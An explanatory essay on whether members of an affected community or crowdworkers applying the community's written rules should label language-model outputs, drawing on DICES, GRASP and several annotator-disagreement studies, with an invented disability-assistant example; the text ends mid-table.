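# Who should label: community members, or crowdworkers following the community's rules

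## Two ways to turn a community's norms into labels

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and then adjust its behaviour in a second stage called post-training. In this stage, a person called a rater may read one of the model's answers and record whether it is acceptable, or read two and record which is better. Each recorded judgement is a label, and many thousands of labels together change how the model answers everyone.

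Labels for insult or condescension may depend on who makes them, while labels for arithmetic mostly don't. Many groups also have their own norms about how others should speak to them. A developer who wants a model to follow such norms can get labels in two ways. Members of the affected community can judge the model's answers, or the community can write down its norms and the developer can pay crowdworkers to judge the answers by those rules. Crowdworkers here are raters whom a developer hires from a general online pool or through a vendor, without asking whether they belong to the community.

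The running example here is an invented company that is building an assistant to help disabled users with travel, benefit forms and letters to employers. An organisation of disabled people has given the company the rule "do not frame disability as something to pity". The company has 2,000 of the assistant's answers to label, and 40 members of the organisation are willing to help. In one answer, the assistant correctly explains how to book a wheelchair ramp at a railway station, then adds how inspiring it is that the user still travels. A crowdworker may read that last remark as warmth, while a member who has heard it from strangers for twenty years may read it as pity.

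### How a label reaches the model

A safety label is a judgement that a text is harmful, toxic, rule-breaking or acceptable. Developers use these labels to train a classifier, usually a smaller model that takes in a text and returns the probability that a label applies. In the invented case, the company would train a classifier on the 2,000 labelled answers and then pick a threshold, say 0.8. When an answer scores above the threshold, the software withholds it or has the assistant generate another. The classifier can also remove offending text from training data. Social media companies apply their content policies this way and need labels made under those policies, as Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021).

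Combining raters' labels can discard their disagreement before training starts. If five raters judge the railway answer and two call it pitying, a majority vote records only "fine". The company could instead train on the proportion who called it pitying, 0.4, which preserves the split.

A preference comparison is a judgement about two answers to the same request. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found comparisons at the centre of all six. In the older method the developer uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, then

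P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model currently scores the railway answer 1.5 with the inspiring remark (A) and 0.5 without it (B). The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. A choice of B therefore narrows the gap much more than a choice of A widens it, and enough choices of B reverse the order.

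Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters, and it depends on the share of raters who prefer each answer. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85 in A's favour. That number doesn't show who the other three were. They could be the only three disabled people in the pool, and the next step would still train the assistant towards the answer they rejected.

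A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, while keeping it close to its earlier version. Several later model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2, use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and fine-tunes the language model directly on the comparisons, but depends just as much on whoever made them.

Many projects collect both kinds of label in one sitting. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (nine answers yield 36 pairs) and also ticked boxes, for instance to mark whether an answer denigrated a protected class. Chalkidis found no mention of those boxes being used to train the reward model. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic, in its work that same year, dropped the weakest preferences. Dropping these comparisons is a sensible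 way to cut noise, but it may discard useful labels for a norm like the one about pity, where the two answers can differ by a single sentence and a rater's preference may be weak as a result.

### Who judges, and what they are told

The two routes differ in more than the choice of person.

| | Members judge | Crowdworkers apply community rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | In-group raters: people who identify with the group that the text concerns | Mostly out-group raters: people who do not |
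| What they are told | "Does this answer talk down to you as a disabled person?" | "Does this answer break the rule below?", with definitions and examples |
| What one label records | One member's own view | One person's reading of the rule |
| What a split between raters suggests | Members differ, or someone slipped | Someone misapplied the rule, or the rule has a gap |

Röttger and colleagues named the distinction in the second row of the table. In descriptive labelling, the developer asks raters for their own views and treats disagreement as part of the data, as in an opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, the developer asks raters to apply one stated rule and set their own views aside. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. A researcher studying how beliefs vary needs descriptive labels, while an engineer who needs a model to behave in one specified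 way needs prescriptive ones. They criticize projects that never choose between the two, because the resulting labels neither capture the range of opinion nor encode a single position.

Under descriptive labelling, nobody has fixed a right answer, so a real difference of opinion and a careless click look alike in the data. Under prescriptive labelling, somebody has to write the rule. It will have gaps that raters fill with their own judgement, and it may present the majority's view as neutral if marginalised people had no part in writing it. But anyone can read the rule and object to it. An experiment by the same group also showed that detailed instructions can make raters agree much more.

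The first two rows of the table are separate choices. Members can apply a written rule, and crowdworkers can give their own opinions. Anthropic did the latter in 2022, when by Chalkidis's account it mostly left its crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Anyone who compares members' own views with crowdworkers' rule-based labels is therefore changing both the person and the instruction. If the labels differ, the comparison alone doesn't show which change was responsible. The invented company could find out by having some of its 40 members also label a batch under the written rule.

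### What agreement scores measure

Projects often report how far their raters agree, corrected for chance. For example, two raters, Ana and Ben, label the same ten answers from the assistant, and each marks three as pitying and seven as fine. They agree on two of the pitying answers and six of the fine ones, which is eight answers out of ten, or 0.80.

Some of that would happen by chance. Two people who scatter such marks at random, each calling 30% of answers pitying, both mark a given answer as pitying with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both pass it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Luck alone gives agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

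kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when one label is rare. If Ana and Ben had each marked only one answer as pitying, and not the same one, they would still agree on eight out of ten, but chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for missing labels, so it is useful when no rater sees every item. For Ana and Ben's first set of labels, alpha is 0.55.

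None of these scores measures whether a label is right. Suppose two crowdworkers both flag the one answer that contains the word "tragic" and pass everything else, including the railway answer and another like it. They agree on all ten answers, so their kappa is 1. If the members would have flagged all three, the crowdworkers have missed two of the three violations despite their perfect score. The project can find this error only by comparing the crowdworkers' labels with gold labels, which it treats as correct, so it has to decide who sets the gold labels.

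The meaning of an agreement score depends on the labelling instructions. Röttger and colleagues accept agreement as a useful but noisy measure of quality under prescriptive labelling, but argue that under descriptive labelling it measures at best how subjective the task is. Recruitment can also inflate agreement. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened candidates partly by how well their judgements of sensitive content matched those of its own researchers. Raters picked for thinking alike will tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence of how anyone else would judge the same content.

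### Three meanings of "community"

In this literature, "community" can mean at least three things. It can be a demographic category, such as everyone who ticks "disabled", "woman" or "over 60" on a form. It can be people who share an experience, such as the women journalists whom one project asked to label harassment aimed at women journalists. It can also be an organised body with its own rules, such as an association of disabled people or an online forum with moderators.

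Most studies use the demographic category. Röttger and colleagues list group differences found in earlier work, mostly between groups defined by race, age or LGBTQ+ identity. Broad categories are also much easier to recruit from. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for human perspectives, reports that each extra demographic filter sharply shrinks the pool of available people, and that even a modest step beyond two gender groups can make large-scale collection infeasible.

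In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Their leanings were consistent across nationality, age and gender, which is evidence that identity does not affect every label. The breakdown covers only those three attributes, so it can't show whether disabled and non-disabled raters would have differed on those scenarios.

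The third meaning, an organised body, matters especially for the choice between the two routes, because only such a body, or somebody acting in its name, can write community rules for crowdworkers to apply and revise them when they turn out to have gaps. But an organised body can be unrepresentative. The 40 volunteers in the invented case belong to one organisation and had the time and inclination to come forward. They don't include disabled people who have never heard of the organisation, or who left it after a quarrel. The company therefore has to make a decision about an organised body, using research that is mostly about demographic categories.

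### What developers disclose about their raters

In 2022 a reader could still find out roughly who had shaped a model, and Chalkidis collects the details. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, 53% of them Southeast Asian and 17% from the United States, three quarters of them under 35. Anthropic relied mainly on US crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, 68% of them White and about 10% LGBTQ+. Neither company's documents for later models include comparable details.

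*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It scored 13 companies on what they make public. Twelve of its indicators concern how a company acquires its data, and three of those cover the sources of new human data, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average company met 31% of the twelve. OpenAI met 8%, Anthropic 25%, Google 33% and IBM 100%. The index does not cover workers' backgrounds beyond location, so a disabled reader could not learn even from IBM's full score whether any disabled person had judged the model's answers.

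Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's score sheet in the same index, gives Anthropic zero on all three human-data indicators. Anthropic treats its sources of human data as proprietary. It had published rater instructions with its earlier research, but the scorers could not confirm that it still used them.

Newer documents add little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a short passage on crowd workers. It lists their tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and commits the company to fair pay and safe workplaces, but does not give the workers' numbers, countries or backgrounds. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which came out a day later, mentions "vendors" and "experienced professionals" who create data, but does not cover who rates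 answers.

OpenAI published that summary because the EU's AI Act requires one, a requirement enforced since 2 August 2026. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and 46 models for which the group could find none, and gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. A better summary would not help much here, because the form has no question about who rated the model's answers.

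Academic work has a milder version of the same problem. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of natural language processing papers from 2018 to 2025, found that papers often omit raters' demographics, training and pay, as well as agreement scores and how disputed labels were handled. Studies that evaluate models reported less of this information than studies that build datasets.

Models now do much of the work. Meta had already acknowledged in 2024 that most of Llama 3's training data for this stage came from models. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and adds that specialised models may write examples for safety and evaluation. This covers only the writing of examples, so how much of the judging models do is unknown.

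Anthropic has publicly gone further. It trains Claude with a "constitution", a written set of principles that an archived Anthropic page describes as a basis for judging outputs. According to Toloka's *Claude models explained*, a blog post from a firm that sells labelling, Anthropic says the principles in the current version, from January 2026, help generate preference rankings. Anthropic's *Model training notice* also describes human reviewers who compare several answers for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the judging they do.

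A model that ranks answers by written principles is doing prescriptive labelling, the job that the second route gives to a crowdworker. This has already happened with a norm about disability, when Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution in 2024. Chalkidis thinks the principle most likely came from a study, in which Anthropic took part, that gathered principles from about 1,000 American adults. If so, the norm came from a sample of the general public and did not need an organisation of disabled people to write it.

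## How safety ratings differ between demographic groups: the DICES dataset

Before paying anyone, the invented company wants to know whether people from different groups label the same answers differently. Some of the densest public evidence on this for chatbots comes from DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset Google Research released in 2023. Most labelling projects hire three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. DICES has at least 60 ratings for nearly every conversation, along with demographic details about the raters.

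### How Google collected the ratings

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
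| Raters excluded for poor work | 19 | 13 |
| Ratings per conversation | 123, or 104 after exclusions | 60 to 70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Recruitment balanced by | Age group and ethnicity | Country and gender |

For DICES-350, the team crossed three age groups (Gen Z, millennial, Gen X and older) with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, White) and aimed for equal numbers of raters in all twelve combinations. After the exclusions, there were 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine and 21 Asian raters, and 13 who identified with more than one group. Each rated all 350 conversations.

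The team excluded people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the same data, adds a third ground for suspicion, an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters, followed by a manual check. This filter could remove some of the disagreement the dataset was meant to preserve. The exclusions were also uneven across demographic groups, as 14 of the 19 people excluded were men and none was Latine.

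The background survey asked raters whether they had a disability. None of the comparisons below uses the answer, so the company can't learn from them how disabled raters differed from other raters.

### One "yes" makes a conversation unsafe

Eight of the 16 questions in DICES-350 concern harmful content, and four concern unfair bias. One covers misinformation, one covers political affiliation, and two cover company policy, such as whether the chatbot endorses brands or celebrities. Raters answered each question "yes", "no" or "unsure".

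Aroyo and colleagues then combined each rater's answers about a conversation into one overall rating. The rating is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer is "no". Of the 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

The rule pushes the unsafe share up. Suppose a rater has the same small chance p of answering "yes" to each of k questions, independently. Then

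P(unsafe) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2.5%, this gives 33% for 16 questions and 46% for 24. Real answers aren't independent, since someone who ticks one box about bias will probably tick another, so the true effect is smaller. But equally strict raters will still mark more conversations "unsafe" on a longer questionnaire, which is a reason not to compare the two samples' totals.

The rule also hides raters' reasons. If one rater objects to a slur and another to the promotion of a soft drink, they count as agreeing. DICES keeps the separate answers, so a researcher interested in one norm can use them, but the group comparisons below mostly use the overall rating.

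### Company experts against the crowd

Each conversation in DICES-350 has a gold label from Google's in-house trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety tests. One expert proposed each label and a pool of five checked it. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared these labels with the majority vote of the 104 raters.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
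|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the crowd majority disagree on 34% of conversations (119), nearly always because the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd majority didn't. The crowd majority flagged only 40% of the conversations that the experts called unsafe, even though a single "yes" to any of the sixteen questions made a rater's rating "unsafe". Majority voting explains part of the gap, because 33% of individual ratings were "unsafe" but only 24% of majority votes were.

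The crowd's labels matched the experts' gold labels 66% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue against treating this figure as the crowd's accuracy, because the two groups have different expertise. The experts know the company's policies, while crowd raters know from their own lives and surroundings what does harm.

The first half of that claim is well supported. In one conversation, a user looks forward to setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the chatbot joins in. The experts marked it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the law varies between US states. Raters can't be expected to work out a company's internal policy from two questions on a form. Experts and crowd cited the policy guidelines about equally often, but often for different conversations. Their use of that reason correlated at 0.39, compared with 0.70 for political affiliation and 0.66 for harmful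 content.

There is less evidence for the second half of the claim. The experts cited bias over inherited attributes such as ethnicity more than twice as often as the crowd did (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias over gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%). In another conversation, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot answers that it may not be the best person to ask. The experts called this unsafe, but 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. So the crowd was more lenient in the category where lived experience ought to matter most. But a majority vote is a poor test of lived experience. Only 21 of the 104 raters were Asian, too few to form a majority even if all of them had objected.

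These results support only limited conclusions about experts in general. Wang and colleagues had no information on the experts' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of background. Half of the conversations in the sample also had an "unsafe" gold label, far more than a company would normally see, so the 34% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

### Which groups differ

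In an example that recurs in these papers, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the reply unsafe, while Wang and colleagues report 71% and 44%. The groups are so small that the difference between 36% and 44% of the 25 White raters is two people.

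One conversation proves little, so Homan and colleagues looked for patterns across both samples, with 1,340 conversations, 252 raters and about 101,000 overall ratings. They used Bayesian multilevel models, which in simplified form are

rating = baseline + this rater's leaning + this conversation's leaning + effects of group membership

The model estimates a separate leaning for each rater, so it doesn't treat one harsh rater's 350 ratings as 350 independent pieces of evidence about her group. Because the model is Bayesian, every estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

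Ethnicity alone made no clear difference between the main groups, but ethnicity combined with gender did. In the model, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give a rating other than "safe". The effect of severity also differed by ethnicity. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of giving an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts had graded benign to 53% for those graded extreme, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points.

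Some of these results are fragile. Only ten raters were Indigenous. Indigenous raters without a college education were estimated to be 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the plausible range, 0.79 to 15.71, includes no difference. The models have no term for country, although many raters lived in India, so part of the "South Asian" effect may be an effect of country. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent about whether older or younger raters were stricter. Group membership and data-collection phase together accounted for 28% of the variance in ratings, and adding the combinations of traits that give the paper its title raised this only to 30%. Phase had larger effects than any demographic trait.

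Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked instead whether the members of a group agree with each other. Their main measure is a ratio:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Krippendorff's alpha measured agreement within each group, and a counterpart of it measured agreement between groups. If a group shared a norm that outsiders lacked, we would expect the ratio of the first to the second to be above 1. On DICES-350, neither age nor gender alone produced a ratio that stood out, but Latine raters did stand out, at 1.14, as did several combinations of ethnicity and gender.

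| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

To check whether such figures could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, keeping each rater's labels fixed, and counted how often the shuffled groups gave a more extreme result. All five of these ratios passed this test. But testing dozens of figures will usually turn up a few that look unusual by chance, and only two results from DICES-350 remained significant after a correction for this. One is the ratio for White men, which Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute to their choosing "safe" nearly three times as often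 as "unsafe". The other is that Latine women had unusually high agreement with everyone else, and neither result looks much like a community applying its own norm.

Which group agrees most also depends on the measure. Latine raters agree with each other most by alpha, but Aroyo and colleagues show that White raters agree most by the share who pick the most popular answer. Alpha was low in every group, so one or two members would represent any of these groups poorly. Even among Latine women, alpha was 0.238, barely above the 0.20 that Wang and colleagues found between individual crowd raters and the experts.

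The GRASP analysis also covered D3, a set of social media posts that about 4,300 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness. Region and age both mattered in D3. The groups worth recruiting separately therefore depend on the task, so a developer can't copy the list from DICES.

### Categories, communities and shared questions

The DICES team recruited raters by demographic category, so the dataset could completely miss a norm that only a community's active members know. Some groups also have very few raters. The team based its recruitment on combinations of age and ethnicity, but only two raters were White millennials, and Prabhakaran and colleagues judged some of these combined groups too small to test. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), which compares the raters of eight datasets, lists only 15 Black and 7 Indigenous or Pacific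 Islander raters for DICES-990.

All the raters within a sample answered the same written questions, so any differences DICES shows between groups arose under shared criteria. The task was prescriptive in form, but the researchers treated disagreement as data. A company that plans to give a community's rules to outside raters therefore can't assume that written criteria will remove the effect of who the raters are. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because the questions were broad and no second group of raters answered an open question for comparison.

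The conversations also limit how widely the evidence applies. In them, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and 22% touch on race. An assistant that helps with benefit forms will mostly produce more routine text, and any offence in it will usually be subtler.

### How well demographics predict a label

Researchers continued to use DICES in 2025 and 2026, often to test how well models can imitate human raters. *SimBench* (2025) includes DICES-990 among its tests of how well models simulate people, and *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) draws on DICES for its demographic data. If a model could reliably answer as a Black woman over 45 would, developers might be tempted to use it instead of recruiting raters from that group.

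That hope depends on demographics strongly predicting ratings, and in DICES they don't seem to. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement among the DICES raters (an alpha of 0.24) but only a weak link between their ratings and their demographics, which it attributes to the complexity of judging harm. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that most DICES conversations are not polarised, while two older datasets of toxic and hateful posts contain many polarised items. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected about 32,000 ratings of generated images from 30 demographic groups and also got an agreement score of 0.24, so low agreement isn't limited to text.

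Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran the most direct test. They combined DICES-350 with four other datasets, on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment, totaling 147,297 labels from 2,614 US raters. They then trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular rater would label a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, the rater's identification number, or both.

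When the test used new texts but raters the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions a little and the raters' identification numbers improved them far more. When the test used new raters, demographics added almost nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues traced this difference to raters with a unique combination of traits. Demographics had helped mainly with those raters and gave no consistent gain for common profiles, which means that the model had used the traits to identify individuals and learn their habits, and had learned almost nothing about groups.

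This is strong evidence against predicting a person's label from their demographics, but weaker evidence against group differences, as the lynching conversation shows. According to Homan and colleagues' figures, 16 of the 23 Black raters and 9 of the 25 White raters called the reply unsafe. Without knowing a rater's ethnicity, the best guess for each of these 48 labels is "unsafe", which is right 52% of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for Black raters and "not unsafe" for White raters is right 67% of the time. That is a modest gain from one of the starkest gaps in the dataset. If 30% of one group and 35% of another called a conversation unsafe, knowing the group would not change any guess, even if the gap were real. Most conversations are probably like this, so an average over all of them will make demographics look useless.

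Orlikowski and colleagues cite conflicting results from earlier work by Fleisig and others, in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) review this literature in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* and conclude that demographics explain only part of the disagreement between raters. For hate speech, for example, race helped predict labels, but gender and education did not. It helped a great deal to know how raters use social media and whether they think toxic content online is a problem.

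They still want developers to recruit widely, because they argue that people affected by a system should have a say in it, even if they often agree with everyone else. They also distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. A rater whose label is far from the average is statistically biased, but if she belongs to the affected community and knows more about the case than the other raters, the average may reflect the others' prejudice. A project that screens out raters for disagreeing could therefore remove its best informed ones.

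### When the content touches the group

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmfulness ratings depend on the rater and how much on the text. They paid 100 people on Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, according to their own values. They chose mostly borderline requests. Each person rated every request and filled in questionnaires on demographics, moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

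| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits, each by itself | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the request | 27.3% |

Raters who had encountered more abuse online gave higher scores, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Ethnicity, religion, income and sexual orientation did not end up in the model as separate predictors. Li and colleagues point out that the design lowers the share of total variance that rater traits explain, because most of the variation was between requests. That is fair, but the correction is small. Of the variance that the features of the request leave unexplained, rater traits account for about 3%, or about 9% when their combinations are included.

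Some traits had no effect on their own but affected how raters judged particular kinds of content. For instance, ethnicity and sexual orientation changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children. These effects were statistically clear but very small.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found the same pattern in a larger body of data. They tested up to 19 rater traits against more than 300 features of the wording in four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive posts, using a statistical method that shrinks weak effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, the only effects of rater traits that remained were in combination with a feature of the text. For example, hateful words had a larger effect on the ratings of Reddit comments the older the rater was.

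In D3CODE, the offensiveness data that the GRASP analysis calls D3, about 40% of the surviving effects paired a rater trait with a kind of word. For instance, women appeared to rate posts with prostitution-related slurs as more toxic. Maurer and colleagues also split the D3CODE raters at random into two halves with similar demographics and ran the analysis on each. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, so some of what looks like a group's view in one sample of raters will not appear in another.

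The fourth dataset had a different result. The only rater traits consistently linked to ratings across all three of its subsets were opinions about the post itself, such as whether it should be removed, and these are nearly the same as the label.

Maurer and colleagues conclude that a project should have many women of different backgrounds label the posts that contain slurs against women, but can use fewer raters where groups don't differ. The invented company would then have its 40 members label the answers in which the assistant talks about disability, and have others label the answers about train times. The answers about disability would be hard to find, because the wording features that worked best in these studies were largely lists of hateful and vulgar words. The remark about how inspiring it is that the user still travels contains no such words.

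## Labels from targeted groups compared with labels from outsiders

DICES shows how groups differ in labeling a wide range of conversations, most of which have little to do with the groups being compared. The invented company needs a comparison closer to its own case, in which members of a group and outsiders label the same texts about that group. Researchers have run versions of this comparison since at least 2016.

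### Activists, Chicago residents and raters' beliefs

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Waseem compared labels that feminist and anti-racist activists gave to tweets with labels from amateurs hired without any selection. The amateurs labelled more of the tweets as hate speech, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) notes that this happened even though both groups had been trained. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues describe the extra labels as mistakes, which assumes that the activists were right. They also object that Waseem treated feminists and anti-racists as one group. An activist against one kind of prejudice may be an outsider to the group targeted by another. They cite a finding by Davidson and others that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in White-aligned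 language.

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) chose insiders for their knowledge of local slang and gang activity. A violence prevention organisation in Chicago found them two African American residents, one of them an outreach worker. The outsiders were two social work students, one African American and one White. All four labelled the same 1,851 tweets for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets all included images and came from people in the online network of a teenage gang member.

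The two residents received no definitions, because the researchers wanted to learn from them what the categories meant. The two students had a briefing that drew on the residents' knowledge, spent a week reading the profiles of twenty users, and practised on 100 posts with feedback.

| Label | Students, merged | Residents, merged | Correlation between the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 6.7% of tweets | 23.6% | 0.38 |
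| Loss | 18.0% | 19.9% | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 12.6% | 15.5% | 0.78 |

The students' labels came close to the residents' on loss and substance use, but not on aggression. When the students and residents disagreed about aggression, it was the residents who saw it about 95% of the time. Many of these tweets included images of hand gestures. In interviews, the residents said that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. A hand gesture in the image didn't make either student significantly more likely to label a tweet aggressive, so hiring more students would probably not have exposed the problem. Outsiders might similarly miss the significance of the assistant's remark about how inspiring it is that the user still travels.

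Knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the residents may have labelled generously because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they know, and that the students may have held back to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. With two people in each group, the study can't separate these explanations. The residents also disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of the tweets.

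A labeler's group membership may also matter less than their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 US crowdworkers rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, without defining either term, and then answer questionnaires on seven attitudes. For the five anti-Black posts, offensiveness ratings correlated at −0.51 with a scale of racist beliefs and at 0.45 with the belief that hate speech does harm. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and White raters 3.59. This gap is 0.30 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15 if the two groups were equal in size. Racist beliefs were therefore associated with about 26% of the variance in ratings, and race with about 2% (the squares of the correlations).

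The raters' race made no significant difference to how racist they found these posts. *Annotators with Attitudes* also found no difference between Black and White raters in how offensive they rated posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected one.

The comparison somewhat favors beliefs over race as an explanation for the ratings. Only 13% of the raters, about 83 people, were Black. The scale of racist beliefs partly measures whether someone denies racial inequality, and one of the five posts plays down anti-Black racism, so a rater who agrees with that post will find it harmless almost by definition. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, the links between beliefs and ratings were in the same direction but weaker.

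A company that recruits by identity will get raters with differing beliefs. It could recruit by belief instead, but then it would largely be choosing the labels in advance. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that the effect of identity also depends on the task. For example, it appears when raters judge toxicity, but not consistently when they judge how similar two words are.

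### Three pools with one definition

Patton's residents and students differed in their instructions as well as their backgrounds, but Goyal and colleagues gave all their raters the same instructions. A vendor recruited three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Candidates had to score at least 75% on a screening test about toxicity, and they saw explanations of their mistakes. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups to avoid teaching raters an official answer to the cases under study.

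Each pool rated the same 25,500 news comments, giving every comment five ratings. The researchers chose a third of the comments to mention African Americans, a third to mention LGBTQ people, and a third to mention neither group. To limit raters' exposure to toxic comments, they drew only 30% of the comments from those an automatic tool had scored as likely toxic. All raters saw the same definition of a toxic comment, roughly one so rude or unreasonable that it would drive people out of a discussion. They chose between very toxic (−2), toxic (−1), unsure (0) and not toxic (1).

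Goyal and colleagues counted a comment as high-disagreement if a group's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point. For toxicity, 12.4% of comments were high-disagreement with the African American pool and 12.5% with the LGBTQ pool. The rate was 8.5% for insults, about 6% for attacks on someone's identity, and under 1% for threats and profanity.

Some comments split the pools completely. One mocked prejudice by sarcastically suggesting that a man wasn't brown enough to count as a terrorist, and all five control raters called it toxic while none of the African American raters did. Another made an insinuation about race by pointing out, with a "jus' sayin'", that a killer was black and his victims white. Every African American rater called that one toxic, and no control rater did. Four of the five control raters also flagged a sympathetic comment from someone who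 feared for the gay members of their family, while no LGBTQ rater did. These examples come from the 100 widest gaps between the pools, so they aren't typical.

The disagreement ran in both directions, though outsiders were somewhat more likely to be the ones who rated a disputed comment toxic. Goyal and colleagues report that, among the high-disagreement comments, 7.2% were toxic by the control pool's average and 4.5% by the African American pool's. These figures make sense only as shares of all 25,500 comments, because a gap of a full point between the two averages nearly always puts one of them on the toxic side. Together they account for most of the 12.4% of comments in dispute. For the LGBTQ comparison, the figures are 6.6% and 5.3%.

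The overall differences look tiny partly because disagreements in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average. The table gives the control pool's odds of applying each label divided by the other pool's odds, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Label | Control against African American pool | Control against LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
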